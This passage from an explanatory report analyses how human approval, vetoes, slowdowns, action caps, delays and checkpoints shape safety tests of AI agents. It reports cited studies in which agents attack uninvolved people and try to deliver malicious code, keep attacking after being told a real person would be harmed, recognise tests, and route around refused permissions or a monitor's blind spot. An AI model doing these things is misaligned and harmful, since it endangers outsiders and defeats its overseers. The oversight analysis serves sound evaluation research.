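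$$18\tau + 8(T-\tau) > 10T, \quad\text{or}\quad T < 5\tau .$$

With eight turns, each turn lasts 7.5 seconds, so defecting becomes profitable with 37.5 seconds left. If the partner can respond in half a second, defecting becomes profitable only in the last 2.5 seconds. In follow-up sessions with two to 60 turns, cooperation rose almost steadily as the turns became shorter, and with one-second turns it came close to the level in continuous time.

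Cooperation between the players can harm other people. Friedman and Oprea mention a computer system from the early 1990s that let airlines monitor and match each other's fares quickly. According to the US Department of Justice, the system helped airlines keep prices high, costing consumers up to $2 billion.

Real time doesn't always favour cooperation. Friedman and Oprea cite a 1993 study by Huberman and Glance of a version of the game in which players are spread out in space. Cooperation vanished once the players stopped making their moves at the same time. Huberman and Glance concluded that making everyone move at the same fixed intervals can artificially increase cooperation.

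For AI agents, the effect may depend on how quickly they respond. An agent that needs ten seconds for each decision gets about six moves in a minute, fewer than the students had in the eight-turn version. Two such agents might cooperate less in real time than two faster ones, because each has longer to profit from defecting before the other can react.

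## What does approval at every step do to the result?

Approval at every step can make an agent look far safer than it would be on its own. When a reviewer vetoes a bad action, nobody sees what the agent would have done after taking it. The agent also knows from the approval requests that someone is watching, which may change how it behaves. Finally, the agent's score depends partly on the reviewer's skill, because a careful reviewer can make up for a reckless agent.

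### How much difference can a reviewer make?

Suppose an agent proposes a violation in 1% of its steps and takes 200 steps in a run. A reviewer sees a share $v$ of those steps before they take effect, and vetoes a share $c$ of the violations among them. The chance that at least one violation takes effect during the run is

$$P = 1 - \bigl(1 - 0.01\,(1 - vc)\bigr)^{200} .$$

| Review | Steps with an executed violation | Runs with an executed violation |
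|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 86.6% |
| Every step, catching 95% of violations | 0.05% | 9.5% |
| One step in five, catching 95% of violations | 0.81% | 80.3% |

All three rows describe the same agent. A test that holds every action until the reviewer has judged it would give the 9.5% figure. If the same reviewer supervises the agent live and judges only one step in five in time, the figure is 80.3%, barely better than with no reviewer. The reviewer recognises violations equally well in both cases, but most violations go through unread when the agent runs live.

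Counting only executed violations also makes this agent look the same as a much safer one. An agent that proposes a violation once in 2,000 steps and has no reviewer also commits at least one violation in 9.5% of its runs. Without a reviewer, the first agent would do so in 86.6% of its runs. A test with step approval therefore has to report proposed violations as well as executed ones.

### What would the agent have done next?

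Serious violations often take several steps, so if a reviewer vetoes an early one, the test can't show whether the agent would have taken the later ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges at the UK AI Security Institute and measured how far each model would go in attacking people who had nothing to do with the challenge. The stages of an attack ran from investigating an outsider, through steps such as creating a fake identity, to trying to deliver malicious code.

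All eight models often investigated outsiders. But Anthropic's Mythos 5 went on to attempt delivery in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. If a cautious reviewer had vetoed the investigation, the models would have looked much more alike. A reviewer who allows the harmless early steps learns more about the agent but has less time to prevent the harm.

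The calculation above also assumes that the agent's chance of proposing a violation stays at 1% at each step, whatever has happened before. A veto can easily change that chance. The next table keeps the reviewer who sees every step and catches 95% of violations, but varies how the agent reacts to its first veto.

| After its first veto, the agent | Runs with a proposed violation | Proposed violations per run | Runs with an executed violation |
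|---|---|---|---|
| carries on as before | 86.6% | 2.0 | 9.5% |
| never proposes another violation | 86.6% | 0.9 | 4.3% |
| proposes violations in 5% of its steps | 86.6% | 6.4 | 26.8% |

Without a reviewer, each of these agents would commit two violations per run on average. The number of proposed violations is therefore a poor guide to unsupervised behaviour once vetoes affect the agent. The share of runs with at least one proposed violation is a better guide, because the agent proposes its first violation before the reviewer has vetoed any. This share can still be wrong if the reviewer mistakenly vetoes a permitted action early in the run and the agent reacts.

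Agents seem to vary a lot in how they react to refusals. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports on question-answering agents given questions that their search results could not answer. When the search tool refused instead of returning irrelevant text, three models declined to answer 83.7% of the time on average, up from 24.4%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. A refused search is much milder than a refused payment, so the figures themselves may not apply to payments.

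An agent may also look for a way around the refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described refusing several permission requests, after which the agent continued with another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the boundary. A user would want the agent to try another approach if it avoids the original problem. But the refusal has made the next violation harder to catch if the agent reaches the same forbidden result by a route the reviewer doesn't recognise.

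### Counting what the agent tried to do

Researchers were counting blocked attempts before language-model agents existed. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch a learning program play Atari games and block any move that would cause a "catastrophe", defined separately for each game. In Pong, for example, the program had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen. The person watched for four and a half hours, and the researchers slowed the games down to make this possible. They then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions and let it take over.

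No catastrophe took effect in Pong. But after the program had mastered the game, it still attempted about one catastrophe per hundred games. When the researchers stopped it from learning, the rate fell to about three per thousand, so they concluded that continued learning made it forget what to avoid. Someone who looked only at the catastrophes that took effect would have thought the program had learned to avoid them completely.

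The results were worse in Road Runner, a chase game. The program could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but the program could still gain points by dying elsewhere. After 16 million frames, it found a place at the top of the screen where the classifier failed to detect the danger, and its death rate rose almost to that of a program with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the classifier's training data, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

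Attempts take longer to study as they become rarer. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, and the program attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations. Collecting the 120 examples that the classifier needed took about four hours. At the later rate of one attempt in 100,000 observations, it would have taken about 110 days.

Counts of attempts can also exaggerate the danger. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested an automatic checker that compares each of an agent's tool calls with a set of formal rules. In simulated customer-service tasks without the checker, five models executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed a record. With the checker, they executed none, but it stopped 1,702 calls across two versions of the test. Even half of those stopped calls would be about 26 times the 33 executed without the checker.

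Many of the stopped calls would probably have done nothing. In 551 cases, the call didn't match the agent's tools, often because the agent had tried to use a tool on the customer's device. Agents also repeated calls that the checker had blocked, though less often when it explained which rule they had broken. Evaluators can get a more useful total by counting each distinct action once and separating attempts that could have succeeded from those that couldn't.

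### Does a request for approval tell the agent it is watched?

An agent that has to ask for permission knows that somebody, or some program, will judge its request. It may also infer this from a silent delay. *Opening the Box Changes the Cat* (2026) models an agent that treats blocked actions and timeouts as evidence that something is monitoring its reasoning. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it is under review. It then waits ten minutes for an action to run, which happens half the time under review and 2% of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, its estimate should rise to

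$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.02} \approx 86\% .$$

How this belief affects the agent's behavior is harder to determine. The most relevant measurements concern models that suspect they are in a test, which is different from knowing that a reviewer must approve the next step.

In the hacking challenges, Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models mentioned it much more often and attempted to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the later models were better aligned or just better at recognising the test. Because the comparison is between different models, it can't show that suspicion caused the better behaviour. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning.

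A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as at least partly an alignment test in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the rate of recognition during the task could lie between the two figures or outside them.

Suspecting that the world is fake can have the opposite effect from suspecting an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, yet it attempted delivery in 32% of runs. A model may attack more readily when it treats its victim as imaginary, and the test would then overstate how often it attacks real people.

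According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test much more often during such tests than in production. In simulations of ordinary use, three measures of this awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their production rates. This suggests that a more realistic setting can reduce test awareness, though it doesn't remove it.

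Telling a model that it is in real use is less effective. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that such a statement in the instructions didn't reliably convince models that they were dealing with real users. An experiment that compares "observed" and "unobserved" instructions may therefore compare two groups of agents that both suspect they are being tested.

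None of these studies isolates the effect of an approval prompt. Coding agents request permission in ordinary use, so the prompt is strong evidence that the agent is supervised but weaker evidence that it is being tested. The prompt could make an agent more careful, or less careful if the agent leaves the judgement to the reviewer and proposes actions it would otherwise have ruled out. Reporting the agent's proposals wouldn't correct for either effect, since both change what it proposes.

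The wording of the prompt might matter as well. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated a July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5, during an evaluation, tried to slip malicious code into a real person's software project. They added up to 16 statements to the model's notes indicating that the project's maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every simulated run, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that this would harm a real person. A similarly direct question in an approval prompt, such as whom the action will affect, might bring out a judgement that the agent doesn't apply while working. If so, removing the prompt would remove the good behaviour too. This is conjecture, because the experiment didn't include approval prompts.

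### Whose skill is in the score?

The same agent can get very different results with different approvers. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compared automatic approvers for coding agents. In one set of tasks, harm occurred in 19.7% without approval and in 14.8% to 18.8% with five approvers that judged only text. With an approver that also received a report of each command's effects, the rate was 6.7%. In another set, replacing only the approver built into Claude Code reduced the share of harmful outcomes from 62.7% to 6.9%.

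The text-based approvers missed harm that wasn't visible in the command. In one task, the agent ran a script that seemed to check a project's software dependencies but actually read a file of secrets and tried to send it out. A stricter approver wouldn't necessarily have helped, because nothing in the request pointed to the problem.

Human reviewers have the same difficulty. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to build a file from the raw invoice rows instead, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so the reviewer can recognise the violation only by connecting the request to earlier steps.

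The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces. The last column of the table applies each group's catch rate to the agent that proposes a violation in 1% of 200 steps, assuming the reviewer sees every step.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Runs with an executed violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
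| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 66.8% |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 58.0% |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 47.9% |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 38.4% |

The difference between the last two interfaces could be due to chance, but the overall decline is large. These reviewers all caught far fewer violations than the 95% in the original example. Even with the best interface, 38.4% of runs would contain an executed violation, four times the 9.5% with the ideal reviewer.

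These figures assume that the agent waits for each decision. If it instead acts every 6.6 seconds, a reviewer who takes 33 seconds per decision can judge only a fifth of its actions. Even with the best interface, 81.8% of runs would then contain an executed violation, less than five percentage points below the figure for no review.

Reviewers also refuse safe requests. With the best interface, they refused 14.2% of them. At that rate, they would wrongly veto about 28 of the 198 permitted steps in a typical run and correctly veto only one or two violations. If nearly every request were safe, real reviewers would probably refuse less often and might miss more violations. But even a fraction of those mistaken vetoes would give the agent plenty to react to before it proposed its first violation.

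The result also depends on the reviewer's experience. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes made errors the automatic checks didn't catch. Beginners fixed 16.7% of these hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. In 79% of the cases where participants missed an error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants fixed 27.8% of the errors in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing their earlier results, so an agent tested late in such a study could appear safer because its reviewers had improved. The errors were faulty code, not broken rules, so the exact rates may not apply to alignment tests.

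Reviewers may disagree about which actions are risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) measured reviewers' agreement about which of 125 agent actions were risky and found a score of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Changing the reviewer can therefore change how many violations a test records, unless evaluators define violations separately from the reviewer's judgment.

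### Did stepping in help?

To tell whether a veto helped, evaluators need to see what would have happened without it. A count of vetoes doesn't show this, because the agent might have corrected itself anyway, or the reviewer might have spoiled a run that was going well.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this in a simulated online shop, where agents handled refunds, recalls and stock. An AI supervisor watched a recorded run and could replace one pending irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. It didn't know whether the run would end in success. The test then worked as follows:

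1. The program restored the shop to its exact state before the pending action.
2. It carried out the supervisor's replacement and let the original agent continue alone, five times.
3. It restored the same state again, carried out the agent's original action and let the agent continue, also five times.
4. It subtracted the second success rate from the first.

A result of +80 points means the intervention helped a great deal, and a negative result means it did harm. The supervisors saw 62 failed runs and 25 successful ones.

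| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Average change in success on failing runs | Intervened in succeeding runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

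All five supervisors stepped in on nearly every failing run, so they would score almost equally on a count of interventions. In the replays, their interventions often failed to save the run, and some supervisors chose better replacements than others. Interventions in successful runs did almost no damage.

An intervention can still make a run fail. The clearest example is from a version of the task where the AI models saw the whole failed run and could change any step. Most of them rewrote the final email to the customer, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts, compared with one in five after its original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead replaced a refund of €2.66 with one of €12.26. The agent failed in all five attempts after this change, but succeeded in three of five after its original refund.

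GPT-6.1 Sol was better at diagnosing failures afterwards (+45.2 points) than at preventing them live (+30.6). When supervising live, it often stepped in early to make the agent read a document, then left the later decision to the agent. Although the other three models tested in both roles showed no clear gap, skill at reading transcripts after a test may be a poor guide to skill at approving actions during one.

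In the live version, the agent still waited for the supervisor. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote an average of 8,660 tokens per decision, which would take more than two minutes at the 64 tokens per second that Tang and colleagues treat as realistic. GPT-6.1 Sol would need about 16 seconds. The two best supervisors also wrote the most, so their lead might shrink if the agent didn't wait.

Canale and Soulis studied AI supervisors and agents that made honest mistakes, so their results don't show how well people would choose replacement actions, or how an agent determined to break a rule would respond to one. But their method also runs the original action, so it shows what would have happened without the veto.

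### When approval is part of the product

A good reply to these criticisms is that if a company never lets its agent make a payment without a person's consent, a test without that person measures a system that nobody uses. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that evaluators should treat the model, its surrounding software (including approval steps), its environment and its user as one system. On this view, the reviewer's skill belongs in the score, and 9.5% is the right figure for an agent that always works under that reviewer.

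The reply also covers the agent's knowledge that someone is watching. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if a task makes a model suspect a test, the same task should make it suspicious in real use as well, so the test can still be representative. By the same reasoning, an agent that behaves well in a test because it has to ask for approval will keep behaving well in real use as long as it has to ask there too.

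This defence is convincing only if approval works in use as it did in the test, and often it doesn't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Even if a reviewer reads every prompt carefully, an approval may be out of date by the time the action runs.

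More approval requests may not help if they tire the reviewer. In a mathematical model by Turan, sending more actions to a reviewer who tires improves safety up to a point and then reduces it. Although the model did not measure real reviewers, it gives evaluators a reason to match the workload as well as the interface, since 12 decisions in 20 minutes are much easier to judge carefully than hundreds in a day.

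Users can also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. A test in which they approve every step would measure a form of supervision they have partly given up.

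## What do designs that give people time to react preserve, and what do they hide?

Besides requiring approval for every step, a test can give people time by freezing the simulation while they look, slowing it down, limiting how often the agent acts, delaying actions that can't be undone, or stopping the agent at set points so that someone can review its recent work. All of these make oversight easier than it would be with an agent running at full speed. Some can also be used outside a test. A company can limit an agent's actions or delay its payments, but it can't freeze a market. How misleading the test is therefore depends mostly on whether the same method will be in place when the agent is in use.

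### Freezing everything during review

In a full freeze, the simulation stops when a reviewer asks to look or an alarm goes off. The agent, the clock and any simulated people stay paused until the reviewer lets them continue. The reviewer can read the agent's reasoning, check a supplier's records or ask a colleague without using up the time left to prevent harm.

The freeze means reviewers don't have to understand an action and decide what to do within the reaction window. If they have to trigger the freeze themselves, the test still measures whether they notice the action in time. If the simulator freezes automatically at every suspicious act, the test measures only their judgement. Reviewers who miss a harmful action with unlimited time will probably miss it in a hurry too, so a bad result is informative about real-time oversight. But a good result doesn't show whether they could have reached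 the same judgement in time.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long paused simulations to find out what an operator is aware of at a given moment. In SAGAT, a method Endsley introduced in 1988, the simulation stops, the displays go blank, and the operator answers questions about what was happening, what it meant, and what was about to happen. In a rival method, SPAM, the operator answers questions while the activity continues. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* explains that SAGAT was made for simulations and SPAM for real-time research.

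Researchers disagree about whether to pause a run when questioning operators, partly because either method can disturb the person it measures. In one experiment that varied the pause and the blank screen separately, both affected operators' awareness and workload. Asking questions without pausing was also intrusive, and how intrusive depended on what the questions were about. Evaluators who freeze a run several times should treat measurements after the first freeze cautiously, because the reviewer may be working differently than in an uninterrupted run.

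Freezes also distort measurements of time. *A taxonomy and rating system to measure situation awareness in resuscitation teams* describes a study of medical teams in training that avoided freezes, partly because repeated interruptions would have made the exercise less realistic and changed how long teams spent on key clinical tasks. Freezes would distort a measurement of oversight latency in the same way.

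When Endsley's SAGAT freezes a simulation, it blanks the screen. Operators can't use the pause to catch up, as they could in a freeze for review, so their answers reflect what they knew while the simulation was running. Evaluators of AI oversight could do the same by stopping a run at a random moment, hiding the display and asking the reviewer what the agent was doing. A reviewer who can't answer probably wasn't in a position to intervene.

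In real use, a supervisor can usually freeze only the agent. Everything else carries on, so an approval can still go out of date, as in the invoice example.

### Slowing the clock

Slowing the simulation's clock gives the reviewer more time for each event without stopping the action. If the simulation slows the world and the agent by the same factor, the agent's situation doesn't change. For example, a snake that would have moved two cells while the agent was thinking still moves two cells.

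Suppose harm follows the first visible sign after a random time with a mean of 60 seconds. The time has an exponential distribution, which means that the harm is equally likely to arrive in the next second however long it has already held off. The reviewer takes 45 seconds from that sign to stop the agent. If the simulation runs $k$ times slower than normal, the probability that the harm comes first is

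$$P_k = 1 - e^{-45/(60k)} .$$

| Slowdown | Mean time from first sign to harm, on the reviewer's watch | Harm comes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 minute | 52.8% |
| Twofold | 2 minutes | 31.3% |
| Fivefold | 5 minutes | 13.9% |
| Tenfold | 10 minutes | 7.2% |

The fivefold slowdown gives the same result as a full-speed test with a reviewer who needs only nine seconds. A company that relied on the 13.9% figure would be assuming that its reviewer works five times as fast as they actually do.

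With this distribution, evaluators can work back to the full-speed figure:

$$P_1 = 1 - (1 - P_k)^k .$$

Putting in 13.9% and a slowdown of five gives 52.8% again. But the formula only works if harm arrives in this way. If harm always came exactly 40 seconds after the first sign, the reviewer would be too late every time at full speed. At one-fifth speed, the 40 seconds would become 200, the reviewer would always be in time, and the test would show no failures.

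Slowing the simulation may also change the reviewer's latency. An hour of simulated work takes five hours to watch at one-fifth speed, and a reviewer who has waited that long may be slower to notice when something happens. If the latency rose from 45 seconds to 90, harm would occur before the reviewer responded in 25.9% of the slowed runs.

Slowing a test down is still useful for finding out what people can do when speed isn't the obstacle. It also keeps some time pressure on the reviewer, unlike a full pause. Saunders and colleagues might have collected far fewer examples of good oversight if they had run their Atari games at full speed.

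#### Slowing only the agent

A developer can slow an agent, though not the real world around it. Lester Leong proposed this for artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in the post *Slowed ASI*, which treats an AI's total intelligence as the product of its quality, its speed and the number of copies. On this view, reducing the speed and the number of copies while keeping the quality high would leave a useful system that people can control.

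*AI Alignment via Slow Substrates* (2024) describes how Leong later tried part of the idea in a game. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older language model, played StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, build an army and fight without taking turns. The model received a text description of the game and replied with a list of orders. It normally took about 6.2 seconds to respond, and Leong added a delay while the game kept running.

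| Added delay per response | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 6.2 s | 10 |
| 12.3 s | 9 |
| 18.5 s | 7 |
| 24.6 s | 2 |
| 30.8 s | 0 |

Short delays barely affected the results, probably because the game kept carrying out the model's queued orders while it processed its next move. With about six more seconds of delay, the model went from winning most games to losing most. Its opponent was the game's built-in rule-based program on the easiest setting, so a large enough speed advantage can make up for very limited skill.

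The experiment included no human players or supervisors, though Leong hopes to test whether a weaker intelligence can supervise a stronger one that runs more slowly. Supervising also differs from winning a game, because a person who can outpace a slow agent may still not understand what it is doing.

A commenter on the post raised a more serious objection, that the model had never learned to play at these speeds and so didn't know how to make the best of being slow. A slow player that did know might rely on automatic defences and long-term planning instead of close control of each unit. Slowing an untrained agent would then make it look less capable than it could be, and therefore safer. Leong replied that future reasoning models might work out the right strategy without extra training. If so, the results for GPT-3.5 would be a poor guide to how much a slowdown would restrain those models.

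Slowing only the agent gives people more time to react if the harm needs further steps from the agent, such as copying files one at a time. It doesn't help once the agent has sent a payment, because the bank processes it at the usual speed. Slowing the agent also means it acts on older information.

### Capping actions per minute

A cap limits how many actions an agent can take in a given period. A program between the agent and its environment counts the actions and holds back any above the limit. This gives the reviewer fewer actions to follow while the environment runs at its normal speed.

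The best-documented dispute over such a cap concerns AlphaStar, a program built by the AI company DeepMind to play StarCraft II. In December 2018, it beat the professional players TLO and MaNa five games to none each. DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), reported that the program averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

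Five days later, DeepMind clarified that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions had sometimes been faster than either player's.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, looked at when the bursts of actions happened. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar had a lower average action rate than MaNa and a lower five-second peak (495 actions per minute against 615). But MaNa reached his peak early in the game, by switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, when almost every action mattered.

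Korzekwa also examined 15 matches between professionals. In combat, they mostly peaked at between 200 and 350 actions per minute, and he couldn't confirm that any human had exceeded 450. AlphaStar had sustained more than 500 for over five seconds six times. He thought it had probably won through speed, but he found the comparison much harder than he had expected, because precise orders in battle and nervous keypresses are weighted equally in a raw count.

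With TLO's help, DeepMind then set a stricter limit of 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements (second *AlphaStar* post, October 2019). That is 264 actions a minute, or up to almost 800 on the game's own counter, which can count one of these actions as up to three. TLO described the new version as fair, but Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that there is no generally accepted standard of fairness for such matches. Under the new limits, AlphaStar still placed above 99.8% of ranked human players.

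The cap also affected what the program learned. In simplified training runs, tightening it made AlphaStar weaker, but so did loosening it. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents with a looser cap spent more effort perfecting small manoeuvres and less learning varied strategies. An agent trained under a cap may therefore differ in more than speed from one trained without it. These runs don't show how removing the cap after training would affect an agent.

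The dispute applies fairly directly to oversight, because an agent can act slowly on average but far too fast for a reviewer at the moments that matter. Suppose an agent may take 60 actions an hour. It could take all 60 in the last minute, and a reviewer who needs 30 seconds per action would need half an hour to check them. A limit of one action per minute allows the same hourly total but lets the reviewer keep up.

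Even a per-minute limit restricts the number of actions, not their consequences. One command can run a script that deletes a thousand files. A per-agent limit also does little when there are many agents. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board in July 2026 had taken one action a minute, reviewers would have faced 20 actions every second.

Caps are easy to use outside tests. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international agreement on priorities for AI safety research, describes an IBM framework that limits the rate of an agent's tool calls as one of its milder responses to suspicious behaviour. In more severe cases, it triggers a shutdown that the agent can't recover from.

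### Delaying irreversible actions

A fixed delay holds each irreversible action for a set time, such as ten minutes, after which the action goes ahead unless somebody has cancelled it. A test with a delay measures more of the oversight latency than one with step approval, because the action doesn't wait for a response.

The delay guarantees a minimum reaction window for the actions it covers. Suppose the time a reviewer needs to cancel a harmful payment varies, again with an exponential distribution, and averages five minutes. With a delay of $D$ minutes, the chance that the payment goes through is

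$$P = e^{-D/5} .$$

A ten-minute delay lets through 13.5% of harmful payments, and a 20-minute delay 1.8%. These figures hold only if someone is on duty, so a ten-minute delay may make no difference at night or over a weekend. Hugging Face took roughly two days to notice the intrusion in July, so a short delay would have achieved little unless an alarm had reached someone.

A delay also works only if the designers correctly identify the irreversible actions. Suppose an agent changes a supplier's bank details. The change looks reversible, so it takes effect immediately. That night, the company's ordinary payment run sends $50,000 to the new account. The agent never took an action the designers had listed as irreversible, and nothing about the transfer would have made the payment software hold it. A test whose simulated company has no nightly payment run would miss this failure.

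Companies can use the same delay in their products, though it hinders some of the agent's work. If an agent has to wait ten minutes before buying a concert ticket, the seat may be gone. The delay would hardly matter for tasks such as paying monthly invoices.

Another way to gain time is to make more actions reversible. The Singapore Consensus reports a proposal from Google Cloud for "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them together. It also advises making whoever controls the environment responsible for both halting an agent and reversing its effects.

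Tests can easily exaggerate how well recovery works. In a simulator, one command restores the previous state, including the bank balance and the contents of everyone's inbox. On a live system, a recipient may already have read the agent's email. Zhu and Cai found that evidence on recovery was often incomplete, or came only from environments that evaluators could reset.

### Reviewing work in batches

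With checkpoints, the agent works without interruption until a set point, such as the end of a stage or its fiftieth action, then waits while a person reviews the whole batch of actions. The reviewer can see how the steps fit together, which would help in cases like the auditor's file, where the final request looked harmless by itself.

The Singapore Consensus recommends this kind of review as one of several alternatives to step approval. It argues that people cannot approve every action as agents' tasks become longer and more complicated. It also reports warnings from Perplexity and Anthropic about approval fatigue.

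The Consensus recommends having people make decisions at certain points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. It cites guidance from Singapore's government that lists four occasions for requiring approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Between these points, people can monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use other AI systems to help. They can relax the approval requirements as the agent proves reliable.

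This seems sensible for agents that make honest mistakes, but less convincing for an agent that behaves well because it expects someone to check. Its good record would lead to fewer checks, even though it built that record while vetoes and the prospect of review influenced what it did. The companion report says it doesn't address agents that work exactly as designed while pursuing the wrong goals, so its recommendations shouldn't reassure anyone about them.

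Checkpoints also allow harm before the review begins. In a batch of 50 steps, the agent that proposes a violation in 1% of its steps has a 39.5% chance of proposing at least one. If the agent acts every six seconds, the batch takes five minutes. If a violation does all its harm within a minute, the review will start too late to prevent that harm unless the violation falls in the last ten steps. The reviewer might therefore identify every violation and prevent almost none of the harm, but still get a perfect score on a test that counts violations found in the batch.

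The design also determines whether the reviewer sees every step or a summary. At 30 seconds per step, reading every step of the five-minute batch takes 25 minutes, so the agent spends five-sixths of its time waiting. A summary would be much faster to read, but it may leave out the step that matters. The Consensus cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers producing harmless-looking summaries to exploit people's trust in automated systems.

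Checkpoints suit work that stays a draft until someone accepts it, such as an unmerged code change. They suit emails and payments much less well, unless the agent prepares them and waits for the review before sending them.

### Is it fair to give the reviewer more time?

If an agent starts to reach outside its test environment, as several did in 2026, evaluators with time to react have a better chance of stopping it before it affects outsiders. A pause also makes behaviour easier to interpret and repeat. Evaluators can show ten reviewers the same paused moment and compare their decisions. In live runs, reviewers would step in at different times, and the runs would soon have little in common.

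Like tests with step approval, tests with pauses are more realistic for products that pause in use. According to the Singapore Consensus, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand a task back to a person, who changes the details before the agent continues.

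The main objection is that an oversight arrangement may pass such a test and still fail at full speed. Reviewers may stop nearly every harmful act in a slowed simulation, and the company may then give them the same stop button for an agent running five times as fast. Zhu and Cai warn against treating the presence of a takeover button as proof that people have effective control.

A pause that exists at launch may not last, either. An agent that waits for five-sixths of its time is expensive, and a competitor's agent that doesn't wait will finish sooner. The Consensus cites Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which found that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users reasons to provide less of it. The pause can shrink without anyone deciding to abolish it. In the payment example, cutting the delay from ten minutes to two would raise the share of harmful payments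 that go through from 13.5% to 67.0%, even with the same button and reviewer.

The Consensus recommends placing shutdown controls outside the agent's reasoning process so that the agent can't interfere with them. But a company can still shorten the delay or switch it off.

The objection applies more to some of the five designs than to others. A cap, a delay or a checkpoint can work the same way in the test and in use, and its result stays relevant as long as the settings don't change. A full freeze or a slowed world has no equivalent in most real situations, so its result is mainly about people's judgement and only indirectly about whether they would act in time.

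| Design | How it works | What it preserves | What it can hide | Could it exist in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full freeze during review | The agent and its world stop while a person looks. | Careful judgement and time to consult others | Slow understanding and decisions, and approvals that go out of date | Rarely. People can freeze the agent, but usually not the world. |
| Slowed clock | The agent and its world run at a fraction of normal speed. | The ability to follow events and step in during a run | A reaction window too short for people at full speed | Only in part. Developers can slow the agent, but not its surroundings. |
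| Cap on actions per minute | A program limits how many actions the agent takes in a given period. | The ability to keep up with the number of actions | Bursts within a long counting period, single actions with large effects, and the combined speed of many agents | Yes |
| Fixed delay before irreversible actions | An action waits for a set time, then goes ahead unless someone cancels it. | A last chance to notice and cancel | Harm from actions that the designers wrongly treated as reversible, and hours when nobody is on duty | Yes, where the task can tolerate the wait |
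| Checkpoints with batch review | The agent works freely up to a set point, then waits for a review. | The ability to see how separate steps fit together | Harm that is complete before the review starts | Yes, especially for work that remains a draft until someone accepts it |

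## How can a test be built so that its result holds in real time?

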